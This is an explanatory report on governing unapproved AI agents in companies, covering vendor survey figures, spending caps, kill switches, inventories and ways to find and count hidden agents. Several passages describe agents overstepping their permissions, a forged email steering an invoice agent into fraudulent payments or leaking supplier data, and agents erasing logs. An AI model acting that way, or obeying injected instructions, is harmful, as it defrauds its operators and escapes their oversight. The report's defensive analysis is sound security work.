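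Sponsors can also benefit from how results are presented. The headline of the alliance's press release for the Token survey claims that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents in their environments, but respondents said they had *discovered* such agents during the past year. Some may have removed or registered all of them by the time they answered. Zenity's chief executive said agents routinely overstep their permissions at nine in ten organisations, apparently because only 8% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) said it never happened. But at 53% of organisations it happened "occasionally or sometimes", which is less often than "routinely" implies.

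Okta reports that none of the companies with "advanced" governance struggled to find and stop rogue agents. But companies placed themselves in that group by saying they had continuous monitoring and automated, real-time access controls, so the finding is nearly circular and is weak evidence that buying such controls would help.

### Counts from companies' own systems

Some vendors publish counts from their software instead of survey results. These counts don't rely on respondents' guesses, but each vendor can count only its own customers. Companies that buy software to find unapproved AI may have more of it than most, or may be more careful. The vendors also count different things.

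Reco's *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026) reports 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-size firms. Muncaster (2026), in *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*, calls this figure an estimate. Reco sells AI security software, and its data come from its own platform. SecurityBrief UK lists large enterprises in the financial services, healthcare, retail and consumer sectors among the companies Reco counted.

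The 414 tools per 1,000 employees may include few agents. Reco's category of AI tools includes browser extensions and MCP servers, according to SC Media, so an AI writing aid in a browser might count. Expressing the count as a rate also makes small firms look alarming. A firm with 50 employees and 21 unapproved tools has a rate of 420 per 1,000, but a firm with 10,000 employees is unlikely to have the 4,200 different tools needed to match it.

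Reco's comparison between kinds of software is more useful. Organisations had authorised 79% of their ordinary online software, but 80% of their AI tools had no oversight from IT. If Reco applied similar standards to the same customers for both figures, an unusual customer base cannot easily explain so large a difference. AI tools do not seem to be going through the approval process that companies already apply to other software.

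Nudge Security, which monitors companies' use of online software, counted agents specifically. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that among Nudge Security's customers with at least one agent, the median organisation had seven and about 44% had more than ten. The agents ran on 15 platforms, and more than half of these organisations had agents on two or more. Excluding organisations with no agents raises the median, while missing any agents that Nudge's software cannot detect lowers it. A typical company may still have few enough agents to list by hand once somebody has found them.

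Other counts differ widely. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) gives a median of 54 generative AI applications per organisation, while Nightfall AI (2026) gives a median of 10 or 11 AI tools. Cyberhaven describes companies with fewer than 15 applications as cautious, which would include Nightfall's median customer.

Adoption figures differ just as much. Palo Alto Networks reports that 99% of organisations use agents in their software development pipelines. Snyk's *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), which uses data from more than 500 early users of a Snyk product that scans companies' code, reports agent frameworks or MCP servers in production at only one organisation in five. The two figures could both be right, because they rest on different definitions of adoption, and using an agent to write software is much easier than building one into a product.

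### Which findings hold up

The best-supported finding is that AI gets into companies without approval, because people with different interests report it. O'Reilly, a technology publisher with no security product to promote, surveyed 209 security professionals in September. *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports that over half said colleagues at least occasionally put sensitive data into unapproved AI tools. In a 2025 survey cited by Microsoft, 29% of employees said they used unsanctioned agents for work. These results are consistent with Reco's count and with Okta's finding that 68% of security leaders see at least some unsanctioned AI use. The exact share remains uncertain, and O'Reilly asked about AI tools in general.

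O'Reilly also found that 17% of respondents at companies with a comprehensive AI policy called unapproved use widespread, compared with 35% at companies with a basic policy. Clear rules may well reduce such use. But companies that write thorough rules probably also train their staff better, and respondents who think highly of the policy may be too optimistic about whether colleagues follow it.

Many companies cannot reconstruct what an agent did. Palo Alto Networks found that 40% of organisations had been unable to do so, rising to 46% in the financial sector. EMA found that 46% of respondents could not easily produce a 30-day record. The sponsors of both surveys sell security products, but executives have little reason to invent a practical failure of this kind. Weak governance would help explain it. In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, only 21%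 said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte also has a commercial interest, because it sells advice on the subject.

The incident surveys support a more limited conclusion, that agents have caused harm or come close to it at many large companies. EMA's 29% with a measurable impact is the most cautious figure, but none of the non-vendor surveys here provides an incident rate to check it against. A CISO also cannot use any of these rates as the likelihood in a risk calculation. The 20% annual chance that a fraudster tricks the invoice agent covers one kind of loss from one agent, whereas the surveys report whether anything went wrong with any agent in a whole company. To convert a company-wide rate into a rate for one agent, a CISO would need to know how many agents the surveyed companies had, and about half of EMA's respondents had no reliable inventory of theirs.

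## Must a risk be seen before it can be managed?

A company without a reliable inventory of its agents cannot estimate the risk from each one. Many security leaders argue that such a company cannot manage the risk at all. Okta describes "you can't protect what you can't see" as security leaders' mantra. Its *Securing the agentic enterprise starts with identity* (2026) reports that three of them, including one from Okta, agreed on a similar version at a conference.

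People who repeat the saying don't all mean the same thing by it. In a CIO Dive article sponsored by the security company Palo Alto Networks, one interviewee says that without visibility "the protection simply isn't there". Browne, in *You Can’t Govern What You Can’t See*, makes the milder claim that governance starts with visibility and then requires more work. Browne is a former CISO who now runs a security company, so both versions come from people with a commercial interest.

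### The argument behind the saying

Each step of the risk cycle (identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring) requires information about the agent, so a company that cannot see an agent cannot take any of the steps.

The invoice agent shows why this is persuasive. If a clerk sets it up without telling anyone, the security team will not list it as a risk. The team cannot estimate a 20% chance of a £400,000 fraud, because it does not know that any software is making payments on its own. Nobody limits what the agent's credential allows or later checks whether the controls work.

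The conclusion follows from the premises, but two of them are too strong. One does not allow for partial visibility. A company may be unable to explain why its invoice agent paid a particular bill and still know exactly what the agent's credential allows, which is enough to work out the worst the agent could do.

The premise that treating a risk requires information about the particular agent is also doubtful. Fire doors hold back a fire wherever it starts. Likewise, a company that has found unknown agents before can reasonably assume it has more, and can restrict its payment system to limit what they could do. It has then identified a type of risk without identifying the agents themselves. Most of the disagreement is about how much of the risk companies can treat this way.

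### What the security standards require

The saying is much older than AI agents. SC Media calls it "as old as information security itself" and notes that the top item in the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security measures, has always been an inventory of a company's equipment.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) argues that "enterprises cannot defend what they do not know they have." Attackers continually scan the internet for unprotected machines, and a machine nobody knows about may well have weak settings or lack the latest fixes. After a break-in, investigators also need an inventory of the company's machines to find others with the same weakness. CIS's *First Steps to Overcoming a Lack of Asset Visibility* advises companies to get to know their environment before they put any other safeguard in place.

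This reasoning fits devices better than agents. The first control covers laptops, phones, servers and similar equipment, and someone has to work on a server to fix a flaw in it. Companies can instead put much of their protection against an agent into the systems it uses. A payment system that refuses transfers above £500 refuses them from every agent. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) acknowledges that companies have to reinterpret the controls for agents, which work across many internal systems and outside services.

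Even for devices, CIS does not expect a company to know everything before it acts. It advises companies to identify temporary systems and guest networks, isolate them, or do both. An office guest network keeps a visitor's laptop away from the payment system even though the company knows nothing about the laptop.

The US standards agency NIST (2024) divides security work into six functions in its Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Agents belong under "identify", where a company works out what assets it has, including software and services. NIST states that the order of the functions implies no sequence and that companies should work on them concurrently, although it introduces "protect" with the words "Once assets and risks are identified and prioritized", which seem to put seeing first. A company that follows the framework could cap its payments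 this week and continue looking for agents for months.

A December 2025 draft in which NIST applies the framework to AI partly supports both sides. NIST wants a human to be responsible for an AI system's actions, and nobody can take responsibility for an agent that nobody knows about. It also considers AI systems less predictable than other software and calculates their risk differently, so seeing an agent is only part of assessing it. The draft is not final, and NIST is still reviewing comments, according to its project page, *Cyber SI Profile* (SI stands for "super intelligence", which has replaced "AI" in the name).

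### Deming's remark about measurement

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for work on quality control, rejected a related slogan that is often attributed to him, "if you can't measure it, you can't manage it". Hunter points out in *Myth* that the slogan comes from the middle of a longer sentence, in which Deming says it is wrong to suppose this and calls the idea "a costly myth". The sentence is on page 26 of the third edition of *The New Economics*, according to the Deming Institute's *It is wrong to suppose that if you can’t measure it*. Others credit the slogan to the management writer Peter Drucker, but a blogger at the software company SAP (2010) searched for a citation and found none.

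Hunter suspects that people attribute the slogan to Deming because he valued data and promoted its use earlier than most. But Deming also held that managers have to make decisions about many things they cannot measure, such as how much business one unhappy customer drives away.

Measuring something is different from knowing that it exists, so Deming's remark does not refute the security saying. A manager who cannot count the customers lost to bad service still knows that the service is bad and can improve it. Similarly, a CISO who cannot estimate the probability of a forged invoice getting through can still restrict the invoice agent. A CISO who has never heard of the agent is worse off than either. Deming's remark is a good reason not to wait for precise figures, but it does not explain how to manage an agent that nobody knows about.

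### Limits that work when nobody is watching

The first objection to the saying is that a limit can cap a loss whatever the agent does. Suppose the company's payment system refuses any payment above £500 from the invoice agent, and any payment after its fortieth each day. The agent can then lose at most 40 × £500, or £20,000, a day. To limit the loss, the CISO does not need to know whether the cause is a forged email, a faulty model update or a dishonest clerk.

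The limit holds because the payment system only compares numbers. CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* recommends "deterministically" checking every action an agent proposes before it happens, which means using fixed rules that always give the same answer to the same request. A request for £4,180 exceeds a £500 limit even if a hidden line in an email led the model to make it.

The total loss depends on how long the agent keeps going. If stopping it takes 15 hours, the time Trellix's respondents reported for detecting and responding to an insider incident, the loss is £20,000 × 15/24, or £12,500. If it takes three days, the loss is £60,000. These figures assume the agent spreads its payments evenly through the day, which a fraudster would have no reason to do. If the daily count resets at midnight, the agent can make 40 payments just before midnight and 40 more just after, and lose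 £40,000 within minutes. The last row of the table uses the 54 days OpenAI took to discover its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal.

| Time until someone stops the agent | Loss at an even rate | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | £12,500 | £40,000 |
| 3 days | £60,000 | £80,000 |
| 54 days | £1,080,000 | £1,100,000 |

A daily limit therefore protects a company well only if somebody notices the problem fairly soon. A fixed allowance works better when nobody does. If the agent has £50,000 to spend and a manager has to top it up, the loss stops at £50,000. That protection disappears if the manager tops it up every time without checking the payments.

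Tight limits also leave more work for clerks. The paper supplier's genuine £4,180 invoice is over the limit, so a clerk would have to pay it. The company receives about 2,000 invoices a month and the agent could pay at most 1,200 in a 30-day month, so at least 800 would go back to the clerks. To let the agent pay them all, at up to £10,000 each, the company would have to allow about 67 payments a day, which would raise the daily cap to £670,000.

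### What the loss cap leaves out

The calculation covers only payments that pass through the limit. If the limit is part of the invoice agent's program, it does not apply to a second agent that another clerk has connected to the payment system. If the payment system applies the limit to each credential, three agents with separate credentials can lose £60,000 a day between them. The company gets the most protection by putting the limit on the bank account, because all agents then share the same £20,000, including any the security team does not know about. But even that limit does not cover an agent that orders goods on a company credit card or agrees to a contract by email, because neither action goes through the account.

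Leaked data has no equivalent cap. The invoice agent can read the accounts mailbox, and a forged email could instruct it to send a stranger a list of 5,000 suppliers and their bank details. The £500 limit would not apply because the agent would make no payment. The copied list also could not be recalled, as a payment sometimes can. The company could limit how many records the agent reads in an hour. This would slow a leak but not cap the loss, because a single email about a planned takeover could do more damage than the entire supplier list.

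The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* responds to the objection that a company must know about its agents before it can limit them. That is true of limits set agent by agent, but a limit on a bank account also works against agents the company doesn't know about. To rely on such a limit, the company needs to know less about its agents and more about its own systems: which accounts hold money, where the sensitive data is, and every way software can reach them.

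### What a company must see to trust each limit

**Least privilege** can limit how long an agent has access as well as what it can reach. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete instead of keys that last for years. The invoice agent could receive a credential for one payment to one supplier that expires after a minute, so a thief who stole it an hour later could not use it. The security team must know what the task requires and what the agent's permissions in different systems together allow it to do, but it does not have to watch each payment.

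**Isolation** restricts the agent to an environment where it can reach only listed systems. An isolated invoice agent could connect to the mailbox, the accounting system and the payment system, but could not download a program from an unknown website. The agencies also advise keeping agents where they cannot write to logs, so that they cannot erase evidence of what they did. The company can trust the isolation only if it knows every way out, including some of the connections it permits. For example, the invoice agent needs email to do its job, so it can still use email to send stolen data.

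**Spending and rate caps** restrict how much an agent can do in a given time. The agencies suggest them partly to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious ones. Without a cap on the number of payments, the £500 limit would achieve little, since a fraudster could collect £4,180 in nine smaller payments. The company has to know which agents and accounts the cap covers and who can raise it. The agencies say agents should never be able to change their own privileges, and agents should not be able to change their caps either. The company can test the limit by attempting a payment of £501 and confirming that the payment system refuses it.

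**Refusal by default** means a system rejects every request that no rule permits. The agencies want companies to keep a registry of approved agents and deny access to any agent or key that is not in it. This is the best answer to shadow agents, because the security team does not have to find them. An unregistered agent fails to connect, and whoever set it up has to come forward to get it working. But the method fails if the agent uses an employee's login. The company must therefore be able to tell agents from people, which most organisations in the Aembit survey could not clearly do.

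**Reversible actions** let the company undo a mistake. It could hold every payment for 24 hours, or keep old versions of supplier records so that a clerk can restore the correct bank details. The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and having a person approve the ones that are hard to undo. Reversibility depends on visibility more than the other limits do, because somebody has to notice the mistake in time to correct it. The 24-hour hold on the fraudulent payment would have ended weeks before the paper supplier asked about its unpaid bill.

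In their conclusion, the agencies say that until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and plan for it by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For the invoice agent, that would mean slower payments and more work for the clerks. The agencies also list rigorous monitoring among the "essential prerequisites" for using agents at all, so they do not present containment as a substitute for it.

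### Monitoring an agent and stopping it

Frank Balonis, the CISO of Kiteworks, which sells software for protecting sensitive data, raises a different objection in TechInformed. He writes that CISOs who talk about agents almost always begin with their monitoring, but that most could not stop an agent while it was doing something wrong. On this view, a company can see a risk and still fail to manage it.

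The figures come from Balonis's employer, Kiteworks, which surveyed 225 security, IT and risk leaders for its *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025). On what it calls the watching side, 59% of organisations had a human in the loop, 58% had continuous monitoring and 56% had data minimisation, which restricts the data an AI system receives. On the stopping side, 45% could isolate AI systems from the rest of the network, 40% had a kill switch to shut an agent down quickly, and only 37% had purpose binding, meaning technical limits that confine an agent to authorised tasks and data. Kiteworks puts the gap between the two sides at 15 to 20 points.

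The size of the gap depends on how Kiteworks sorts the controls. A human in the loop can stop an agent as well as watch it, because a person who has to approve a payment can refuse it. Data minimisation also limits agents rather than monitoring them. If both are counted as limits, monitoring stands at 58% and the other five controls average 47%, a gap of 11 points. The gap also depends on the kind of monitoring. In the same survey, 60% of organisations lacked software that detects unusual behaviour by AI, equal to the share that lacked a kill switch.

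The gap between monitoring agents and being able to stop them almost vanishes in Kiteworks' next survey, *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk*. Of its 459 respondents in the second quarter of 2026, 31% reported behavioural monitoring, 30% a kill switch and 26% purpose binding. Elsewhere in the report, Kiteworks puts the kill switch figure at 21%, which would widen the gap to ten points. Kiteworks also acknowledges an inconsistency in its data, since 33% of respondents said they forwarded AI access logs to a central system but only 29% said they generated any. Companies are unlikely to have scrapped nearly half of their monitoring within six months, so Kiteworks probably asked different questions of different kinds of company in the two surveys. Together the surveys are decent evidence that many companies have no quick way to stop an agent, but they do not reliably show that companies are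 much better at monitoring agents than stopping them.

Some of the kill switches may not work either. Kiteworks counts an organisation as having one if it has a formal, documented ability to terminate an agent on demand, but 23% of organisations with AI in production had never tested theirs.

Balonis is right that seeing an agent does not stop it, but the saying that you can't manage what you can't see claims only that visibility is necessary, not that it is enough. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, reaches a similar position using economics and the law of agency. Anyone who delegates work knows less about it than the person doing it, and the usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that all three may fail with AI agents, which act at great speed and scale and make decisions that people cannot interpret. Kolt still names visibility as one of three principles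 for governing agents, alongside inclusivity and liability.

Stopping an agent also requires knowledge of it. The effect of cancelling the invoice agent's credential depends on how the agent gets its access. If it shares a key with two other agents, all three stop. If it uses the clerk's login, the clerk can no longer work. Any sub-agents with their own credentials keep running. If the agent already holds a token that stays valid for an hour, it may have time to make all 40 of the day's payments. A company that knows none of these details can still freeze the whole payment account, which stops every agent, known or unknown, but also blocks every legitimate supplier payment.

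In any case, agents may act too fast for people to intervene in time. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. This removes the human delay, but it still depends on monitoring that can detect the unexpected behaviour.

### When the figures crowd out what matters

The third objection again draws on Deming, who warned in *Out of the Crisis* that nobody can succeed "on visible figures alone" (quoted by SAP). A security team under pressure to show progress on agents will tend to report whatever it can count, and may then work on improving the count.

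Suppose a company has 60 agents and its security team has listed 57 of them, or 95%. If the listed agents can move a total of £50,000 a day and the three unlisted ones can move £450,000, the inventory covers only 10% of the money at risk. The team will probably report that the inventory is complete, because it does not know about the other three agents.

Finding agents is also easier to report than retiring them. Security Boulevard's *Managing AI Agents Is Not Just a Visibility Issue* cites Cloud Security Alliance research showing that 68% of organisations review their agents' permissions, but only about a fifth have a formal process for decommissioning agents. In the same article, Roey Eliyahu, the chief executive of Salt Security, warns of "zombie agents" that have outlived their purpose but keep their credentials. A company could double the number of agents on its list and report better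 visibility without revoking any of those credentials.

Kiteworks' own scoring system has a similar flaw. Its security maturity score gives a company one point for each of 11 controls, so a standing item about AI on the board's agenda counts as much as the ability to shut an agent down. This gives a company that wants a better score an incentive to add the agenda item first, because it is easier.

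These arguments support choosing better information, but none shows that a CISO could manage with less. Giving up the inventory would not reveal the three missing agents. Hunter stresses that Deming wanted managers to use data more than they did, but thought data alone was far from enough. For the invoice agent, a CISO might learn more from following ten payments by hand, from the supplier's email to the bank statement, than from a chart of 2,000 successful ones. The CISO could also ask the payment system's administrator for every credential that can make a payment. The three unlisted agents must be using some of those credentials, even if the administrator's records assign them to clerks.

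## How are agents found and counted?

A security team can find some agents by listing every credential that can make a payment, but this finds only agents that handle money. To find the rest, the team has to search several kinds of record, because each kind misses agents that appear in others.

### Where security teams look

The login system is usually a good place to start looking for agents. When a clerk connects an online AI service to the accounts mailbox, a consent screen lists the access the service is requesting. Once the clerk agrees, the login system records the service's name, the clerk's account, the date and the permissions. Zenity points out that every such connection creates a new token or key, and that companies almost never add these to a central inventory. A review of access grants would miss an agent that works through the clerk's logged-in browser, because the clerk never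 granted it anything. The review would also turn up plenty of ordinary software, such as meeting schedulers, which request mailbox access in the same way.

Network records can reveal agents that never needed a grant. An agent has to send text to a model, so unless the model runs on the same computer, the company's network equipment can log a connection to a model provider. Encryption normally hides the contents but not the destination, time or volume. The timing may be enough to tell an agent from a person using a chatbot, because few people send three requests within seven seconds every time an invoice arrives, day and night. In May, Microsoft (2026) launched Agent 365, its product for managing agents, and extended its network controls to agents on employees' computers, partly to help identify unsanctioned AI use. Network searches miss agents that run on a vendor's computers, such as one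 built into the accounting package.

Companies can scan employees' computers for known agent programs and for the settings that list an agent's MCP servers. Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026) describes a scanner that recognises more than 50 agents and MCP servers by observing their activity. The scanner records each agent's name, version, vendor, computer and user account, and often the address of each MCP server or the command that starts it. It works only on Windows and macOS computers that the company has enrolled, and its list of supported agents would not include a developer's homemade one.

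A list of installed software misses some agents. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) explains that Intune, the company's device-management product, lists only registered Windows apps, and that agents do not always correspond to an app. An agent that runs as an extension inside a code editor might appear in the list only as the editor.

The best evidence of agents built into online software is usually the product's administration page, which may list the AI features that are on and who enabled them. The security team has to check each product separately.

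Developers' agents tend to turn up in cloud accounts and code repositories. A cloud account lists the running programs, the models they can call and the monthly bill for using those models. But an agent on an ordinary rented server looks like any other program, and the security team won't search an account opened with a personal credit card. Searching code for model calls, agent-building libraries and MCP settings can catch an agent before it runs, and is the most likely way to notice that a developer has turned an old script, such as a 2019 invoice script, into an agent.

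Code searches also return abandoned experiments and miss agents built without writing code, which could be the majority at some companies. Zenity reports that Fortune 50 pharmaceutical companies found over 2,000 agents shared across the organisation, and that people who weren't professional developers had built 82% of them. Elsewhere on the same page, Zenity applies the 82% to a different count, so the figure is at best a rough estimate.

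Expense claims can reveal agents that leave no technical trace on the company's systems, such as a £20-a-month service that an employee uses on a home computer. The claims arrive weeks late, show little beyond the supplier's name and don't cover free services.

The remaining method is to ask staff and suppliers. Staff can explain what an agent is for, which no scan reliably shows, and a supplier such as a bookkeeping firm can say whether it uses agents on the company's behalf. But people leave out agents that they have forgotten, are afraid to admit to or don't think of as agents.

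A team short of time could start where other companies have found unknown agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token, 82% of organisations had discovered at least one, most often in internal automation and scripting environments, AI platforms where people build custom assistants, online software with built-in automation, and workflows that developers had created. However, companies find agents only where they look, so the list may reflect where they searched as much as where the agents were.

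### What counts as one agent

Two accurate searches can give different totals. Microsoft's scanner links each copy of a coding assistant to a computer and a user account, so an assistant used by 300 employees could have 300 entries there but only one in a list of approved products. An agent that starts ten sub-agents for each invoice could count as one agent or, if each sub-agent is counted, as thousands a month.

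Suppliers' figures therefore need to be read carefully. Zenity mentions "more than 150,000 total resources tied to agents and automations" at Fortune 50 financial companies, which is a count of resources rather than agents. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May, but it didn't say how many were still in use.

For managing risk, it is sensible to count each combination of owner, purpose and credential as one agent. An invoice agent and any sub-agents it starts count as one agent if they all share a credential. Two copies of the invoice agent count separately if different departments run them with different access.

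### Finding agents in monitoring data

Developers often send records of an AI system's work to a monitoring service to trace errors and control costs. Each record typically shows which model the system called, which program made the call and how long the call took. A security team can search these records for programs missing from its inventory.

*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that does this automatically. At set intervals, it fetches the latest records from two monitoring services, LangSmith and Datadog, and compares the source of each record with the company's registry of AI systems. When a source is not in the registry, the platform creates an entry, marks it as awaiting review and gives an administrator the task of assigning an owner and a risk level. It also records searches that find nothing, so an auditor can confirm that they took place.

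The evaluation gives this method little support. On 6 April 2026, the researchers ran the platform once, on a single workspace belonging to "Acme Financial Services", a name that suggests a demonstration account. The platform found one undeclared AI system, which was a custom-trained classification model with no recorded owner, not an agent. It found the model by scanning the AWS cloud account, where 31 models were available and four were active, not by reading monitoring records. The platform also examined 2,847 monitoring records from LangSmith, but the discovery Bandara and colleagues report from those records was personal data, including 112 full names and 43 email addresses.

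That result raises a privacy problem. Bandara and colleagues stress that their platform does not collect the text of prompts, but some program must have read text in the records to find the names. A company that reuses monitoring data to look for agents may need to restrict who can run the search.

Discovery from monitoring data reveals only systems whose developers connected them to a monitoring service that the security team can search, so Bandara and colleagues cannot be right to claim that it "eliminates the category of unknown AI systems". It could find an invoice agent that the company's developers built properly but forgot to register. It would not find one that a clerk set up with an online subscription, because the clerk has no reason to send anyone monitoring data.

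### What the large suppliers' registries cover

By the end of 2026, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft all offered registries that fill in some entries automatically. AWS (2026) made its registry generally available on 31 August. Google Cloud's *Register agents* and its companion page on automatic registration describe which agents are added to Google's registry automatically. In the table, a runtime is a service that runs agents, and Kubernetes Engine is Google's service for running packaged programs.

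| Registry | Agents it lists automatically | Agents that need manual work or stay out |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Those on AWS's own AgentCore runtime and gateways, across the whole organisation | All others, which somebody enters by hand or from a web address |
| Google Cloud | Google's built-in agents, those on its Agent Runtime, and those on Kubernetes Engine if the developer adds a label | Those on a company's own servers, other suppliers' platforms or unsupported Google services |
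| Microsoft | Those on Microsoft's platforms and on outside platforms that an administrator has connected | Those on platforms that nobody has connected |

Microsoft's registry has the widest reach. It connects to platforms from Amazon, Google, Salesforce, Databricks, Snowflake, Anthropic, OpenAI and others, although the details it can show vary by platform. Microsoft is also giving agents on eleven outside platforms their own identities in its login system, and expects to finish in December. Microsoft's *Agent registry convergence* notes that some identity templates developers created earlier may not appear until someone registers them. Valorem Reply's *Securing AI agents* adds that Agent 365 cannot detect agents on personal devices that never connect to a managed network, or agents inside online software that a company uses but does not own. Another Microsoft product can detect some of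 the agents inside such software. Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month, or $180,000 a year for 1,000 employees.

AWS's registry can give a company the "complete visibility into their AI landscape" that AWS promises teams only if all the company's agents run on AgentCore or somebody has entered the others. Google Cloud's registry can also miss agents, even those running on Google's own services, if a developer omits the Kubernetes label. By default, its automatic registration covers only one project, the unit into which Google customers divide their cloud accounts. An administrator has to configure a wider boundary to include agents from other projects.

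These registries also help developers find and reuse each other's agents. This encourages teams to register agents they are proud of, but a clerk with an unapproved invoice agent still has no reason to come forward. As a result, the registries best cover the agents that a company was fairly likely to know about already.

### What an inventory entry should contain

When an agent misbehaves, the person on duty needs to know whom to call, what the agent can reach and how to cut it off. A list of agent names does not help much with that. An entry for the invoice agent might contain the following.

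| Field | Entry for the invoice agent | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts payable; deputy, accounts manager | Keeps somebody responsible after the clerk changes jobs |
| Purpose | Pay supplier invoices that match a purchase order, up to £10,000 each | Gives reviewers a standard to judge payments against |
| Location | The company's own cloud account | Tells responders where to stop it |
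| Model | Supplier, model name and version; last changed 2 November 2026 | Prompts new tests when the version changes |
| Tools | Mailbox, accounting system, payment system, outside PDF reader | Shows which other systems a fault could affect |
| Credentials | Its own token, unshared, renewed hourly | Lets the team cut off this agent alone |
| Permissions | Read the accounts mailbox and purchase orders; pay accounts on file; no editing of bank details | Puts permissions from separate systems in one place |
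| Found by | Access-grant review and network search, October 2026 | Shows which searches work |
| End date | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews | Forces a decision about whether the company still needs it |

An automatic registry can fill in an agent's model, location and some of its tools. Microsoft says its connected platforms can also supply an owner, but this may just be the person who created the agent. Someone who understands the accounts department has to write an invoice agent's purpose, because "processes invoices" would cover both a correct payment and a fraudulent one.

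The permissions row takes the most work, but it is the one that would have exposed the danger in the earlier version of the invoice agent.

### Reconciling the inventory with what is running

An inventory starts to go out of date as soon as the team finishes it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise companies to compare their inventory periodically with the agents that are running. Suppose a company's inventory lists 140 agents, a new search finds 150 in operation, and 125 appear in both. Then 25 running agents are missing from the inventory, and the search did not find 15 of the agents listed.

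Each of the 25 agents that are running but not listed needs an owner, a review and an entry in the list, or the company should shut it down. The 15 that are listed but were not found running may be idle, retired or missed by the search, so the team should ask their owners before deleting anything. The 125 matches also need checking, because an agent may have gained a tool or permission since its last review.

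How often the company searches for agents determines how long a new one goes unnoticed. If agents appear at a steady rate and the company searches every 90 days, a new agent stays unlisted for 45 days on average, even if every search finds every agent. A weekly search would cut that to three and a half days.

Refusing access to unregistered agents, as the agencies also advise, shortens the delay further because it makes owners register them. But automatic registration can defeat this rule. If a search program adds every agent it finds to the registry, and the payment system admits every registered agent, an unknown agent will gain access as soon as the search finds it. AI Trust OS marks new entries as awaiting review, and the payment system should refuse agents with that status.

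Refusing access without warning can also stop legitimate work. A company could spend a month recording which requests the payment system would have refused, then contact the agents' owners before enforcing the rule. A month would cover the month-end payment run but miss an agent that works only at the end of the tax year.

### Retiring an agent

Retiring an agent mostly means removing its access, and companies often neglect to do this. The Cloud Security Alliance observes that an agent is unlikely to be formally retired if nobody formally took it on. Zenity cites a finding that 62% of non-human identities in AWS environments had been inactive for 90 days but still had access. These identities include keys and service accounts as well as agents. Some presumably serve yearly or emergency tasks, but the rest give attackers a way in that nobody is likely to be watching.

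When the invoice agent reaches its end date, the team should first ask the owner whether to renew it. If not, the team can suspend the agent's credentials for a few weeks before deleting them, in case an important process fails and needs access restored. The team then has to remove the agent's permissions in the mailbox, accounting system and payment system, disconnect the MCP server, cancel the trigger that starts the agent when an email arrives, and end any subscription. The company should delete or archive any supplier details in the agent's memory under its usual rules, but keep the logs because investigators may need them later.

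Updating the registry does not revoke an agent's credentials. AWS's documentation for the preview of its registry makes curators responsible for marking records that are no longer in use. Google Cloud's registry updates automatically when a developer deletes an agent from Agent Runtime. In both cases, a key that the accounting system's administrator issued separately could remain valid. Before marking the agent as retired, the team should try each old credential and confirm that the system refuses it.

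### Estimating how many agents nobody found

A company can use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many agents neither found. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. The ornithologist Frederick Lincoln described it in *Calculating Waterfowl Abundance on the Basis of Banding Returns* (1930), which estimated the number of ducks in North America from the leg bands that hunters sent back.

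Suppose a review of access grants finds 120 agents, a search of network traffic finds 90, and 60 agents appear in both. The company has found 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different agents. The network search found 60 of the 120 agents that the access review had already identified, or half of them. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 90 agents are also about half of the total, which makes the total 180. In general:

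estimated total = (agents found by method A × agents found by method B) ÷ agents found by both

The estimated total here is 120 × 90 ÷ 60 = 180 agents, so about 30 have not been found. A version of the formula that the statistician Douglas Chapman published in 1951 to correct a bias in small samples gives a 95% range of roughly 161 to 198, accounting only for random error.

The estimate assumes that the set of agents stays the same between searches. If the company replaced a third of its agents in the meantime, the expected overlap would fall from 60 to 40 and the estimate would rise to 270, although the true number was still 180. The estimate also assumes that the team recognises when both searches have found the same agent. If it missed ten of the 60 matches because one search listed the clerk's name and the other a network address, the estimate would rise to 216. Running both searches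 in the same week and recording each agent's credential and computer would reduce both errors.

The assumption most likely to fail is that an agent found by one method is no more or less likely to be found by the other. Some agents are easy for every method to find and others are hard. Suppose the company actually has 250 agents. Approved teams run 100 of them on company systems, where the access review finds 90% and the network search finds 60%. The other 150 run in less visible places, where each method finds only 20%.

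| | Agents | Access review finds | Network search finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 100 | 90 | 60 | 54 |
| Hard to find | 150 | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| Total | 250 | 120 | 90 | 60 |

The searches produce the same three numbers as before, so the formula again gives 180. But the company has missed 100 agents instead of 30. The easy-to-find agents make up most of the overlap, which makes the network search look better than it is. The true total is also far outside the range of 161 to 198, because that range allows for chance but not for a failed assumption. The estimate entirely leaves out agents that neither method can reach, such as those on home computers.

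The formula instead overestimates the total when the two methods tend to find different agents. Access grants mainly reveal online services, and scans of laptops mainly reveal local programs. If their overlap were only 20, the formula would give 540, mostly because the two searches cover different kinds of agent. A third search helps because statisticians can use the overlaps between all three to estimate how far the methods depend on one another, but adding searches cannot correct for agents that all of them miss.

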